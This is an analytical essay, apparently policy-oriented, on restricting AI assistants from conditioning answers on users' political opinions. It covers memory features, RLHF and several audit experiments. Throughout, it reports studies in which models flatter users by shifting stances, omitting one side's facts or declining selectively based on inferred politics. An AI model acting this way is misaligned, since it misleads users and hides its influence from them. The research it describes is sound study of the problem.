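# Should AI systems be restricted from conditioning answers on users' political opinions?

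## How an assistant learns a user's politics and what it can change

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI answer questions in ordinary conversation. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million users a month, and that many of them ask about politics. Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same article for all its readers, an assistant writes a new answer for each user, usually in private. That answer can depend on what users have said about themselves or on what the software can guess.

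In political conditioning, an assistant answers the same question differently depending on what it knows or guesses about the user's political opinions. A legislature could ban the practice, permit it only when users ask for it, or leave it unregulated. The right choice depends a good deal on how the assistant learns those opinions, because it can do so in several ways, only some of which leave a record.

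### From the user's words to the answer

Every assistant is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from huge quantities of text to predict the next word. It writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, basing each prediction on all the text that came before. The company's other software assembles the text the model receives, usually starting with a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), then adding any stored information about the user, and ending with the user's question. Users of the same version share the same model, but the text before their questions differs. If that text includes "I'm a conservative", it can change the model's predictions, and therefore the answer, even if nobody wrote a rule about conservatives.

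An assistant can learn a user's politics most simply from the current chat. If someone mentions voting Green while asking about heat pumps, the model has access to that fact for the rest of the conversation. Custom instructions, which are facts and wishes the user types into a settings box, last longer because the software adds them to every new chat.

Stored memory, the notes an assistant keeps from earlier chats, is harder for users to predict. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action*, tried to get political opinions into ChatGPT's memory, using new accounts and an older model, GPT-4o. They typed short statements on abortion, guns, vaccination and diversity programmes up to ten times, and ChatGPT saved none of them. Then they discussed abortion with it and answered its follow-up questions. After eight prompts, it saved a paragraph beginning "Strongly supports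 abortion rights". Immediately afterwards, it saved the statement "I support DEI programs" on the first attempt. On the account with Republican-leaning views, it saved nothing after eleven prompts in favour of gun rights.

The two researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican-leaning persona used "economy" and "local" more often, while answers to the Democratic-leaning persona used "democracy" and "global" more often. This is decent evidence that the route exists, but weak evidence of how much it matters, because there were so few accounts and answers also vary by chance.

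An assistant can also use information from outside the chat. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) gives the example of a family looking for a weekend activity. Meta AI might suggest a country music show based on the home town on the user's Facebook profile, the country artists in videos the user has watched, and a stored note about a partner and two children. Nothing in that example is political, but an assistant could use a history of watching campaign videos in the same way.

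Finally, the model can guess a user's politics without the system ever storing a label such as "this user is conservative". Timoneda cites research by Staab and colleagues in which language models inferred, with high accuracy, personal attributes that writers had not stated. Certain phrases and interests are associated with certain politics in the model's training text, and when they appear in a chat, they influence the words that follow. Timoneda elicited the model's guesses by having scripted users ask, at the end of each conversation, where the assistant would place them on an ideological scale from 0 to 10, which ordinary users rarely think to ask.

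An assistant still has to guess some of a user's views even when the user has volunteered a party label. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) distinguish users who state an opinion on the issue from users who reveal only a political identity. A model can follow a stated opinion by agreeing with it, but to follow an identity it needs a stereotype of what such people think about the issue. Across 13 models, a strong tendency to follow opinions did not predict a strong tendency to follow labels, so training away one habit may leave the other in place.

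### What the main assistants keep

The companies differ more on politics than one might expect, given how similar the products look.

ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of notes, which the software wrote mostly when a user said something like "remember this". In 2025 OpenAI added a background process that reads across many past chats to form a picture of the user, and in 2026 it rebuilt the whole feature around that process. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the new system more easily picks up things that come up naturally in conversation, without being asked to remember them. A political remark made in passing would seem to qualify. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible inputs, and warns that sensitive information can appear in memory if the user shares it. OpenAI makes no exception for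 political opinions in either description. Users can read and correct a summary of what the software has stored, but the summary may omit details, and the list of sources under an answer may not include every factor that shaped it.

Anthropic's default is the opposite. Claude's memory is on for personal accounts, but it does not store politics, health, religion and similar subjects unless the user turns on a separate setting, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. With that setting on, a notice appears each time Claude saves something about these subjects. This limits what Claude stores, but paying users can also ask Claude to search their old chats, and Anthropic describes no matching exclusion for the search. A storage rule also would not stop the model from picking up a user's politics within a single conversation.

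As of May 2026, Microsoft's privacy FAQ stated that Copilot is designed not to personalise based on users' political affiliation or preferences, whatever their settings, and that filters remove sensitive material from past conversations. This is the broadest commitment these companies make on their own pages, but it describes Copilot's design, and users have no obvious way to check it.

Google's Gemini draws on personal data through two features, Memory and Personal Intelligence. Memory uses past chats to generate what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) calls "personalised insights", and may use sensitive information from those chats. It was on by default when it launched in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*. Personal Intelligence connects Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search history, but only if the user turns those connections on. In July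 2026 it was not available in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom or Nigeria, according to Google's *Personal Intelligence* page. A person's emails and photos far exceed what the model can take in at once, so the software selects pieces of them for each question, which Venkatachary's *Building Personal Intelligence* (2026) calls "context packing".

Google acknowledges that Gemini's personalization makes errors. Venkatachary describes "tunnel vision", where Gemini plans a trip to Australia mostly around the user's fondness for coffee shops, and cases where it mistakes a relative's tastes for the user's own. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, gives the example of a father who doesn't like golf but has hundreds of golf-course photos because his son plays. Similar errors could occur with politics, for example if a journalist's inbox is full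 of one party's press releases. Venkatachary and Woodward, both at Google, write that Gemini aims not to make unprompted assumptions about sensitive data such as health, but neither mentions politics. Since November 2026, some users have been able to see and edit a summary of what Gemini holds on them. The feature is officially for paying subscribers in the United States, though Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it working on a free account elsewhere.

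Meta AI saves details when the user asks it to and when the software picks out something relevant, although Meta says the user may have to ask it to save details on "certain topics". Meta (2025) also says it does not use conversations about political views to show people ads, but that promise doesn't cover what the assistant says about politics.

### Why training rewards agreement

An assistant can have all of these features without favouring the user's politics in its answers. If it has a note that the user is conservative, it could ignore the note or use it to find the progressive argument most likely to interest a conservative. The tendency to agree with users comes largely from training, which Timoneda describes in three stages.

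In the first stage, the model learns to predict text. If someone asks for the capital of France, a model with only this training may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany. In the second stage, developers show the model examples of prompts with good responses, and it learns to answer questions. The third stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to the same prompt (typically between four and nine), and people rank them from best to worst. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score well.

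Human raters tend to prefer agreeable answers. The reward model learns this preference from their rankings, and the assistant in turn learns to agree with users. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to move its answers towards what the user believes or wants to hear. This can happen without anyone intending it, because the rankings are an imperfect measure of answer quality. Past a certain point, training the assistant to raise the reward model's score makes its answers worse.

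Developers also try to counter this with guidelines for raters, published rules on political answers, and filters on the model's input or output. They disclose only part of this, so an outsider who sees a conservative and a progressive get different answers usually can't tell whether the cause is a deliberate rule or a by-product of the ratings. That would make it harder to apply any law that depended on the company's intent.

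### What can change in an answer

Timoneda writes an assistant's political behaviour as π(e, s, τ | u, t), where u is the user's political identity as the conversation suggests it and t is the topic. Engagement, e, is whether the assistant takes a position or declines to, and stance, s, is the position it takes when it does answer. The term τ covers what an answer conveys without taking a position, such as through the wording of a refusal. Political conditioning is any change in the value of this expression when u changes.

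A user's politics can affect whether an assistant answers at all. An assistant that gives its opinion on abortion to conservatives but declines to give it to progressives treats them differently, even if the opinion itself never varies. This difference is easy to overlook because a refusal looks neutral.

An answer can also favor one side without changing its stated position. Fu and colleagues had their judges look for several ways this happens. An answer may leave out one side's facts, for example by mentioning the tenants a policy protects but not its effect on building. Framing is subtler, as when an answer gives both sides' facts but hedges only one side's with "critics claim." An answer may also treat one position as the only defensible one, or add a moral verdict that goes beyond the evidence. Tone can change too, from warm to lecturing, while the content stays the same. This is probably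 the least serious of these changes and the hardest to measure.

Answering in the user's language or at the user's level is a different matter. If someone writes in Spanish, the assistant should reply in Spanish, and the facts, the stance and the willingness to answer can all stay the same, though they don't always. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused 90 percent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian and only 19 percent in English. A simpler answer for a twelve-year-old also has to leave out some facts, which is fine unless all the omitted facts support one side.

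### One question, four cases

Suppose a city has rent control, a limit on how much landlords may raise rents, and the council is considering extending it to newer buildings. A user asks an assistant, "Should the city extend rent control?" Supporters say the limit keeps tenants in their homes, and opponents say it discourages building. If the assistant knows nothing about the user, it gives both arguments and no verdict.

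In the requested case, the user adds "give me the conservative reading". The assistant sets out the argument from property rights and housing supply, and the user knows why the answer leans that way. The user may not be conservative, since a tenants' organiser preparing for a debate could make the same request. Strictly speaking, the request changes the question, so the answer is conditioned on the user's politics only if the user says something like "I'm a conservative, so answer with that in mind".

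In the remembered case, the user got help months earlier with a letter to a newspaper. They wrote that they were conservative and wanted the government out of the housing market, and the software stored this. Now they ask about rent control without asking for a tailored answer, and the software begins with housing supply and concludes against the extension. The user may have forgotten the letter or changed their mind since. But they did at least state the stored opinion, and they may be able to find and delete it.

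In the inferred case, the user has never mentioned their politics. Earlier in the chat, they asked about a hunting licence and the "death tax", a term opponents of inheritance tax often use. The assistant again answers against rent control. It could be wrong that the user is conservative, or wrong that they oppose rent control, since plenty of conservatives rent. Unless the software has also stored the guess, the user has nothing to delete.

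In the sponsored case, a party runs the assistant or a campaign pays for it, and the system prompt contains instructions to argue against the extension. If all visitors get the same argument, this is ordinary advocacy. It becomes political conditioning when the argument varies with the visitor's politics, for example if a left-wing visitor reads that the extension would hurt poorer newcomers looking for a flat and a right-wing visitor reads about the rights of owners. A sponsor's slant and adjustment to the user can probably occur together. When Fu and colleagues gave five models an ideological persona through the system prompt, the persona moved the models' starting position substantially but had limited effect on how far they then shifted in response to the user. The personas were types of American voter, not parties, so the parallel is loose.

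### Some legal vocabulary

Several terms come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person, whether it identifies them directly or only when combined with other information. The controller is the person or company that decides why and how to process personal data. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. Special category data is personal data that Article 9 protects more strictly, including data revealing political opinions, religious beliefs or health.

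Political microtargeting is a campaigning term for sending different political messages to different people based on their personal data. The practice is older than political conditioning. The campaign usually chooses the audience and contacts it first, whereas an assistant's user has normally asked a question.

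## Reasons for and against a restriction

The dispute over conditioning answers on political opinions is part of a wider one about how far a language model should adapt to its user. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed that wider dispute shortly after ChatGPT appeared, distinguishes adapting to a user's taste in style, remembering facts about the user, and adapting to the user's values or ideology. There is little need for a law on style preferences, such as a liking for short answers. Whether to restrict adaptation to ideology is a harder question, and much of the benefit and harm the paper expected from it was inferred from analogies with social media and search engines.

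### Shared facts and private answers

People who disagree about rent control can still have a useful argument if they start from roughly the same facts. If conservatives hear only about housing supply and progressives hear only about evictions, each side may conclude that the other is ignoring the obvious. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls this danger epistemic fragmentation, a breakdown of shared knowledge, and warns that assistants tailored to users' preferences could make users more resistant to factual correction. To justify a law on this ground, its supporters have to show that assistants change the facts people hear, not just the tone, and that people rely on assistants too heavily for other sources to fill the gap.

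Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* that expressing a wide range of views across all its users isn't enough for an assistant, though a company might cite that range in its defence. Suppose half the users are left-wing, half are right-wing, and the assistant agrees with everyone. Its answers on rent control would be perfectly balanced overall, yet no user would have met any disagreement. Vishwarupe and colleagues want disagreement to stay visible within each conversation, and they want the assistant to change its position only when it gets new evidence or a new argument, not because the user insists.

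The best reply is that a restriction could fragment people in another way, by sending them to rival assistants. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment with 1,884 Americans. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The researchers then trained copies of the same models on simulated feedback, 90 percent of it from one party. The copies gave different answers to between 12 and 41 percent of new questions on which the parties disagree sharply. A single assistant that adapts to everyone might keep these users together, although Törnberg and colleagues add that it could also divide them in a less visible way. They deliberately made the feedback extremely one-sided, and they did not test whether people leave an assistant because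 it stops agreeing with them.

Some evidence suggests that most people wouldn't be very tempted to leave an assistant that gave both sides. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave about 0.75 to an answer that took their side, just under 0.70 to one with a paragraph for each side, and less than 0.50 to one that took the opposing side. But the drop from including both sides was larger for some groups on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving police funding to social services. One participant objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin". Ratings of single answers in a survey also may not predict which assistant people would choose to use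 every day.

A separate argument is that users can't tell when an assistant has tailored its answers to their politics. Timoneda points out that someone whose question the assistant declines has no way of knowing that it answered the same question for somebody else. Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar argument about advertising in *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting*. They think that informing consumers won't solve the problem, because even sophisticated people are vulnerable when they can't compare what they see with what others see, and that monitoring won't either, because platforms and regulators lack the context to recognise the harm. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Dr Silvia Milano* page gives the example of shoe adverts that crowd out job adverts, even though nothing is wrong with any of the shoe adverts. Similarly, every sentence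 in an answer about rent control could be true while the answer never mentions evictions.

Assistants are easier to check than adverts. Two friends can ask the same question and compare answers, and researchers can run a paired-user test, in which scripted users who differ only in their politics ask an assistant the same question. But few people will compare answers every time they ask about politics, and a single comparison proves little because answers vary by chance. Users therefore can't tell from their own answers whether people with other politics get different ones. This is a good reason for outside audits, but a ban would need further argument.

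### Profiling and hidden influence

Many people would object to an assistant that had to infer their politics before helping them choose a heat pump. Kirk and colleagues worry about software that categorises people without their consent, on thin evidence. They cite a system that took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker valued benevolence, and a remark about making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign of valuing power and conformity. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* adds that profiling can keep people from making sense of important parts of their own experience. For instance, a user who keeps getting discouraging answers about rent control may not realise that the software has classified them as conservative.

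Political guesses are also unreliable because people who agree on one issue often disagree on another. Stray and colleagues asked each participant about four issues, and many gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. Views on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main left-right divide.

One argument against a restriction is that any helpful conversation involves guessing about the other person, as librarians do when they help readers. A language model can't easily avoid this, since a user's wording affects its answer even when nobody has stored a label. Developers can at least discourage such guesses. Kirk and colleagues mention that DeepMind gave its chatbot Sparrow the rule "do not make assumptions about the user". The objection to profiling seems strong when software stores a political guess or applies it to an unrelated question, but weak when the user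 has just volunteered the opinion.

The last argument for a restriction is about the power of a few developers. Timoneda notes that they can change how an assistant treats different political groups without telling anyone, and that nobody outside these companies checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on political answers, but as of July 2026 neither company's guidance covered how a model should treat a user whose politics it had inferred.

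However, a developer that gives everyone the same slanted answer may have just as much influence, so requiring identical answers would leave most of this power intact. Letting users steer the assistant could even reduce the developer's influence. Kirk and colleagues complain of a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few paid raters set the model's values for everyone. In one project, five contractors supplied half the ratings, and in another, about 20 people supplied 80 percent. Conditioning does make a developer's influence easier to hide, because a company could push hardest on the users it thinks it can persuade while its answers look balanced on average.

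### What users may gain

An explanation is often easier to follow when it starts from something the reader already cares about. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues (2018), in *Online Political Microtargeting*, imagine Alice, a 20-year-old with no interest in politics, who sees a Facebook advert about university funding and then reads about the party behind it. Voters have little time for politics, but they may give some of it to a message about their own concerns. An assistant could do better than the advert by explaining to a conservative why some people want rent control, using the example of families who have lived on the same street for decades.

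The same authors warn that a party can mislead voters by presenting itself to each one as a party about that voter's one issue. An assistant would do something similar if it started from a user's values and then left out whatever didn't fit them. But it can start there without leaving anything out, and a user can want both a familiar starting point and a balanced answer. How much people gain from the familiar starting point is an open question. Stray and colleagues measured whether people approved of an answer, not whether they understood the issue better.

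Adults may also ask for a partisan reading. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, count answering such requests among the legitimate ways for a model to serve people with different values. They call a model steerably pluralistic if its answer to a question faithfully reflects a chosen perspective. A model that can't do this is less useful to people who don't share its default values. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can flatten the views of the people in them, so a partisan answer may be a caricature.

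It is hard to see why the law should stop a tenants' organiser from asking an AI system for the conservative case before a debate, when anyone can buy a conservative newspaper. A more serious difficulty is deciding how far such a request extends. Someone who asks for a conservative view of rent control hasn't asked for conservative answers about vaccines months later. If partisan answers are justified only because the user chose them, the system has no justification for slanting the answers about vaccines.

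To correct a false belief, an assistant needs to know what the user believes, but usually not which party the user supports. In research that Timoneda cites, conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and a rule that made assistants ignore what users think could prevent such corrections. If a user says that no city with rent control has ever built new flats, the assistant can respond to that claim without guessing how the user votes. It can also change the explanation while keeping the conclusion the same, which is the opposite of sycophancy. A legislature would still have to separate factual beliefs from political opinions, and some beliefs, such as the belief that an election was stolen, are both.

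### Who decides what counts as neutral

If an assistant must give everyone the same answer, somebody has to choose that answer. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no choice is fully neutral, because a moderate position is still a position and saying nothing tends to help whichever side is already stronger. The default answers also reflect particular preferences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) refers to a "Silicon Valley default" set of preferences, and in the study by Stray and colleagues, liberals liked the ordinary answers of four of the five models more than conservatives did.

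Fisher and colleagues define two ways to approximate neutrality across users. Under uniform neutrality, an assistant gives users about the same answer to the same question, whatever it knows about them. Under reflective neutrality, it shares each user's bias. Fisher and colleagues judge that uniform neutrality does well on usefulness, safety, clarity and fairness but gives users little control, while reflective neutrality gives users control but is less safe and fair. An assistant could still be biased under uniform neutrality, for example by telling every user that rent control is a disaster.

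Although perfect neutrality is impossible, some answers may still be less slanted than others, and Fisher and colleagues themselves think neutrality comes in degrees. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and thought neutral effects were impossible. A law could require the same procedure for every user without guaranteeing that the answers will affect them all equally.

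Stray and colleagues propose a way to choose the common answer. They first discard every answer that has an alternative one side likes better and the other likes no less. From the rest, they pick the answer with the smallest gap between the two sides' approval scores. On all 20 issues, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, and the version with a paragraph for each side won on 12 of them. This is encouraging, but the study covered only the United States and questions about values, and two sides can approve of the same false statement. Someone also has to decide whose approval counts, and Törnberg and colleagues raise the same problem about training a model on feedback from everyone.

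Finally, a government could abuse the power to police political answers. China's rules for generative AI, as Timoneda notes, require content to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025, the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and an administration with the power to define neutrality could define it in its own favor. A rule against treating users differently is harder to abuse, because an inspector only compares two answers and doesn't have to decide which is right. But the inspector still chooses which companies to investigate, which questions to ask, and how large a difference counts as a violation. In the United States, companies could also argue that the answers are their own protected speech.

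### Four candidate rules

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control. Companies apply legal limits that nobody can override, then add their own, and users choose what they like within both. They would let models express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values. The four rules below differ in how much they leave to the user. In the table's requested case, the user says "I'm a conservative, so answer with that in mind", because all four rules would allow a plain request for the conservative reading.

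| May the answer vary with the user's politics? | Requested | Remembered | Inferred | Sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban | No | No | No | No, but the sponsor may argue one side to everyone |
| Ban unless the user asks | Yes | No | No | Only if the visitor asks |
| Ban limited to facts and willingness to answer | In opinion only | In opinion only | In opinion only | In opinion only |
| Disclosure with an off switch | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice | Yes, with notice |

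A full ban would address the objection to profiling most completely. It would do less to protect shared facts or limit developers' power, because a company could comply by giving everyone the same one-sided answer. It would also override the choices of adults who knowingly ask for tailored answers, and it might make false beliefs harder to correct. Before adopting a ban, a legislature would want to know whether assistants change their answers to suit users' politics in ways that matter, whether developers can stop this without making the assistants worse, and whether users would move to partisan alternatives.

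A ban on tailoring answers to users' political opinions unless they ask for it would respect their choice. Users would also know why an answer leans one way, which would address much of the worry about hidden differences between answers. People who want an echo chamber could still have one. The main difficulty is defining a request, which might cover one question, one conversation or everything from then on. If a setting chosen at sign-up counts as a request, the rule would again allow systems to use remembered opinions. Kirk and colleagues point out that personalisation supports autonomy only when users take part without pressure, so an app that kept prompting people to state their politics would undermine the reason for the exception. It would help to know how many people would ask, and whether those who did would end up less well informed.

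A ban limited to facts and willingness to answer would not cover opinions. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes something similar, in which an "objective floor" stays fixed and systems adapt only on legitimate trade-offs between values. Sorensen and colleagues offer a way to separate facts from opinions. They count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. They count it as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population accept it. A law should probably use only the verification test, since large majorities can be wrong.

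In the rent control example, the assistant would have to tell both users that rent control can keep tenants in their homes and that it may discourage building, but it could recommend different votes. This rule would work fairly well at giving users the same facts, but it would do little about hidden influence. Its value depends on whether assistants vary their facts and refusals or mostly their verdicts, and on whether a tailored verdict changes people's minds even when the facts are the same.

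Disclosure with an off switch would keep the benefits of tailoring and give the state the least power over answers. But knowing about a bias may not protect people from it. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced users' political decisions even when the users knew about the bias. A notice might work better if it came with the answer a stranger would have received, so the user could compare the two. However, a company can only disclose tailoring that it has detected, and when a phrase such as "death tax" shifts an answer, there may be no stored label to trigger the notice. Turning off memory wouldn't remove the phrase from the current conversation. The switch therefore needs testing to see whether people use it and whether using it changes their answers.

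## Experiments on whether assistants change their answers

Researchers have tested for political conditioning mostly with variants of the paired-user test, and nearly every experiment has found some change in the answers. The size of the change and which users see more of it vary between experiments. There is least evidence about users who have said nothing about politics.

### When the user names a side

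The simplest design puts one sentence in front of a survey question. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) used this design to collect 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the questions came from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Its data show how Democrats and Republicans answered them, so the researchers could check which party's voters each answer resembled more.

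The analysis focused on the 500 questions that divided the parties most. Without any information about the asker, the models gave answers closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of these questions. When the asker wrote "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the asker identified as a "progressive Democrat", it rose to between 85 and 93 percent. An introduction from a university researcher with no stated politics had very little effect, so the models were responding to the politics and not just to being given an introduction.

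Conservatives therefore moved the models much further than progressives did. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far the whole spread of a model's answers shifted, and found that the movement to the right was about eight times the movement to the left. One explanation is that a model that already gives Democratic-leaning answers to three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left. In support of this, the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for a conservative (a correlation of 0.80) and moved least for a progressive. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that if the models held firm left-wing positions, the most left-wing ones should have resisted conservatives most. But six models are a weak basis for a correlation, and because each shift was measured from the model's starting point, any error in the starting point would tend to produce both patterns.

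Törnberg and Schimmel also tested what the models assumed about an asker who gave no introduction. Before answering, each model had to pick the option the asker wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic option 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a self-described progressive and 19 percent for a conservative. When the researchers asked who was probably asking the questions, 94 percent of the replies described a researcher, pollster or academic. Some of what looks like a model's own left-wing politics may therefore be an adjustment to an imagined liberal pollster. Models' explanations of their answers can be wrong, as Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge. But if this explanation is right, there may be no neutral answer to compare with, and a notice meant to show users what a stranger would have been told might show the answer for a presumed liberal.

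The pattern extends beyond American politics and English. In *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, Soares, de Almeida and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models in Portuguese on 56 pairs of opposed statements about Brazilian politics. The system prompt described the user as left-wing or right-wing, or was empty. All 21 models' answers moved towards the user's described politics, and most crossed from the left half of the scale to the right half for a right-wing user. The answers moved most on the economy and security, and least on corruption and democratic institutions. Larger models were not clearly more prone to this than smaller ones.

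In Soares and colleagues' model-by-model results, most models moved further for right-wing users, but their discussion describes the shifts for left-wing and right-wing users as nearly equal. The first description fits their data better. However, language models wrote the statements, and the right-wing statements may have been worded in a way that made them harder to agree with. That would make the tested models look more left-wing at the start and exaggerate their later movement to the right.

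*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of users' stated politics on models' answers with the effect of weaker signals. The researchers tested ten models on ten contested topics, using questions from election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. In one part, they attached a short biography of the user. Calling the user liberal instead of conservative moved the average answer by 0.61 to 1.48 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference, which suggests that these models infer little about users' politics from demographics alone.

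Another part of the study left out the biography and changed only the vocabulary. A question might mention "undocumented migrants" in one version and "illegal immigrants" in the other. Answers to the two versions differed by 0.74 points on average. Among the seven models whose weights anyone can download, the change of wording reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs. Among the three closed commercial models, it did so in 4.2 percent, and GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of those reversals.

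Of these experiments, this one is closest to the case of the user who writes "death tax". It shows that a user's vocabulary can change an answer even when the system has no label for the user. It doesn't show that the model guessed the user's politics, because a loaded term can also change the question. A question about "illegal" immigrants already contains a judgment, and the model may be responding to that.

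Most of these results come from making a model choose an option on a scale, which few people ask it to do when they chat. The choice of test can matter a lot. Timoneda cites work by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues repeated their wording test with free-text answers, and the effect was smaller in nine of the ten models but did not disappear.

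### Labels against opinions

To test political labels and stated opinions separately, Fu and colleagues wrote 450 policy dilemmas, each with a short invented news item containing evidence for both sides. They asked 13 models to comment on the news item in up to 200 words. Each prompt included a description of the user's political group, a paragraph in which the user argued for one side, both, or neither. Three AI judges scored each comment from -10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

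All 13 models shifted their answers when given only the user's political label. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, shifted by up to 9 points to the right and 7 to the left. Most models also shifted towards a stated opinion. Llama 3.3 70B did so the most, with a gap of 10.3 points between its answers to users who argued from the right and from the left. But the models that followed labels most tended to follow opinions least (a rank correlation of -0.76). Kimi shifted away from the user's opinion, leaning left when the user argued from the right.

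When a user's political label conflicted with the position they argued for, the label sometimes had more influence on the answer. Answers from Kimi and GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right when a user from a group called "Committed Conservatives" argued for a left-wing position. A label stored in an assistant's memory could also outweigh a user's current opinion.

The models changed the content of their comments as well as the verdict. When the models had no information about the user, the judges found that 9 percent of comments left out one side's facts. That rose to 20 percent with a label, 28 percent with an opinion and 39 percent with both. A law that let assistants vary their opinions but not their facts would therefore still apply to much of what these models did.

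The system prompt probably made these shifts larger than they would be in ordinary use, because it told the model that it was writing for a user "whose background is provided below" and asked for an opinion, which comes close to requesting a tailored answer. But each model got only one message, and a long conversation could shift its answers further. Fu and colleagues also compared their AI judges with human raters on 100 comments and found only moderate agreement (a correlation of 0.63), so the direction of the shifts is more reliable than their exact size.

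### Sycophancy or steerability

Researchers disagree about whether these changes in answers are sycophancy. In *GermanPartiesQA*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) argue that they show steerability, a model's ability to take on whatever perspective the prompt sets up. They gave six commercial models 418 statements from German voting advice tools, which match voters with parties, and added descriptions of leading politicians. One prompt presented the politician as the user ("I am Friedrich Merz"), and the other told the model to play the politician ("You are Friedrich Merz"). A sycophantic model's answers should have changed more with the first prompt. The paper's 2024 version reported that the two prompts had similar effects.

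Bleick, Feldhus and colleagues, who also studied German politics, interpreted their results differently. In *German Voter Personas Can Radicalize LLM Chatbots via the Echo Chamber Effect*, they gave models biographies of voters and politicians and described the answers as sycophantic. Biographies linked to some parties, including the far-right Alternative für Deutschland, influenced the answers more than others did.

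The comparison between "I am" and "You are" is clever, but similar effects can have different causes, and very few people tell a chatbot that they lead a political party. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that each explanation is right for some models. Kimi follows labels but contradicts opinions, which looks much more like role-playing than flattery. Llama 3.3 70B barely reacts to labels but readily agrees with opinions, as you would expect from sycophancy. Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models can report which answer the asker wants also fits sycophancy, though it doesn't prove that this is why the models answer as they do.

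Whether the cause is sycophancy or steerability makes little difference to the user, since the answer changes without a request either way. It matters more to a developer trying to fix the problem. To reduce sycophancy, the developer can try to stop rewarding agreement in training. Steerability is harder to give up, because it also lets a tenants' organiser get a good version of the conservative case. A developer would want to keep that ability but stop the model from using it unasked.

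Training can directly cause a model to condition its answers on users' politics, but it doesn't always. Törnberg and colleagues trained small models on feedback that named each user's party. Afterwards, changing the party label changed 19 to 24 percent of Mistral-7B's answers to new questions, but only 3 to 4 percent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's. They trained each model only once, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

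### Whole conversations, with refusals counted

Timoneda's experiment, which covered 7,500 conversations with six systems, is the closest to ordinary use. Timoneda registered the plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. In each conversation, a scripted user greeted the assistant, explained why a topic was on their mind and gave their views over several messages. The user then asked a direct question, such as "So should abortion be legal?", and pressed twice for a clear answer. The user never named a party. The scripts differed only in the user's views, and conversations in a comparison group began with the question.

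Two topics were politically contested (abortion and Catalan independence), two had more settled answers (climate change and Nazism), and the fifth was pineapple on pizza. Two AI judges decided whether each answer took a position and scored those that did from 0 to 10. On abortion, the scale ran from illegal in all cases (0) to legal in all cases (10).

Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out both sides without endorsing either. This makes the refusal rates look worse than they are, since an assistant that explained both sides of rent control and gave no verdict would count as refusing. But this definition allows a comparison that wasn't possible in most earlier studies, between users who get a verdict and users who don't.

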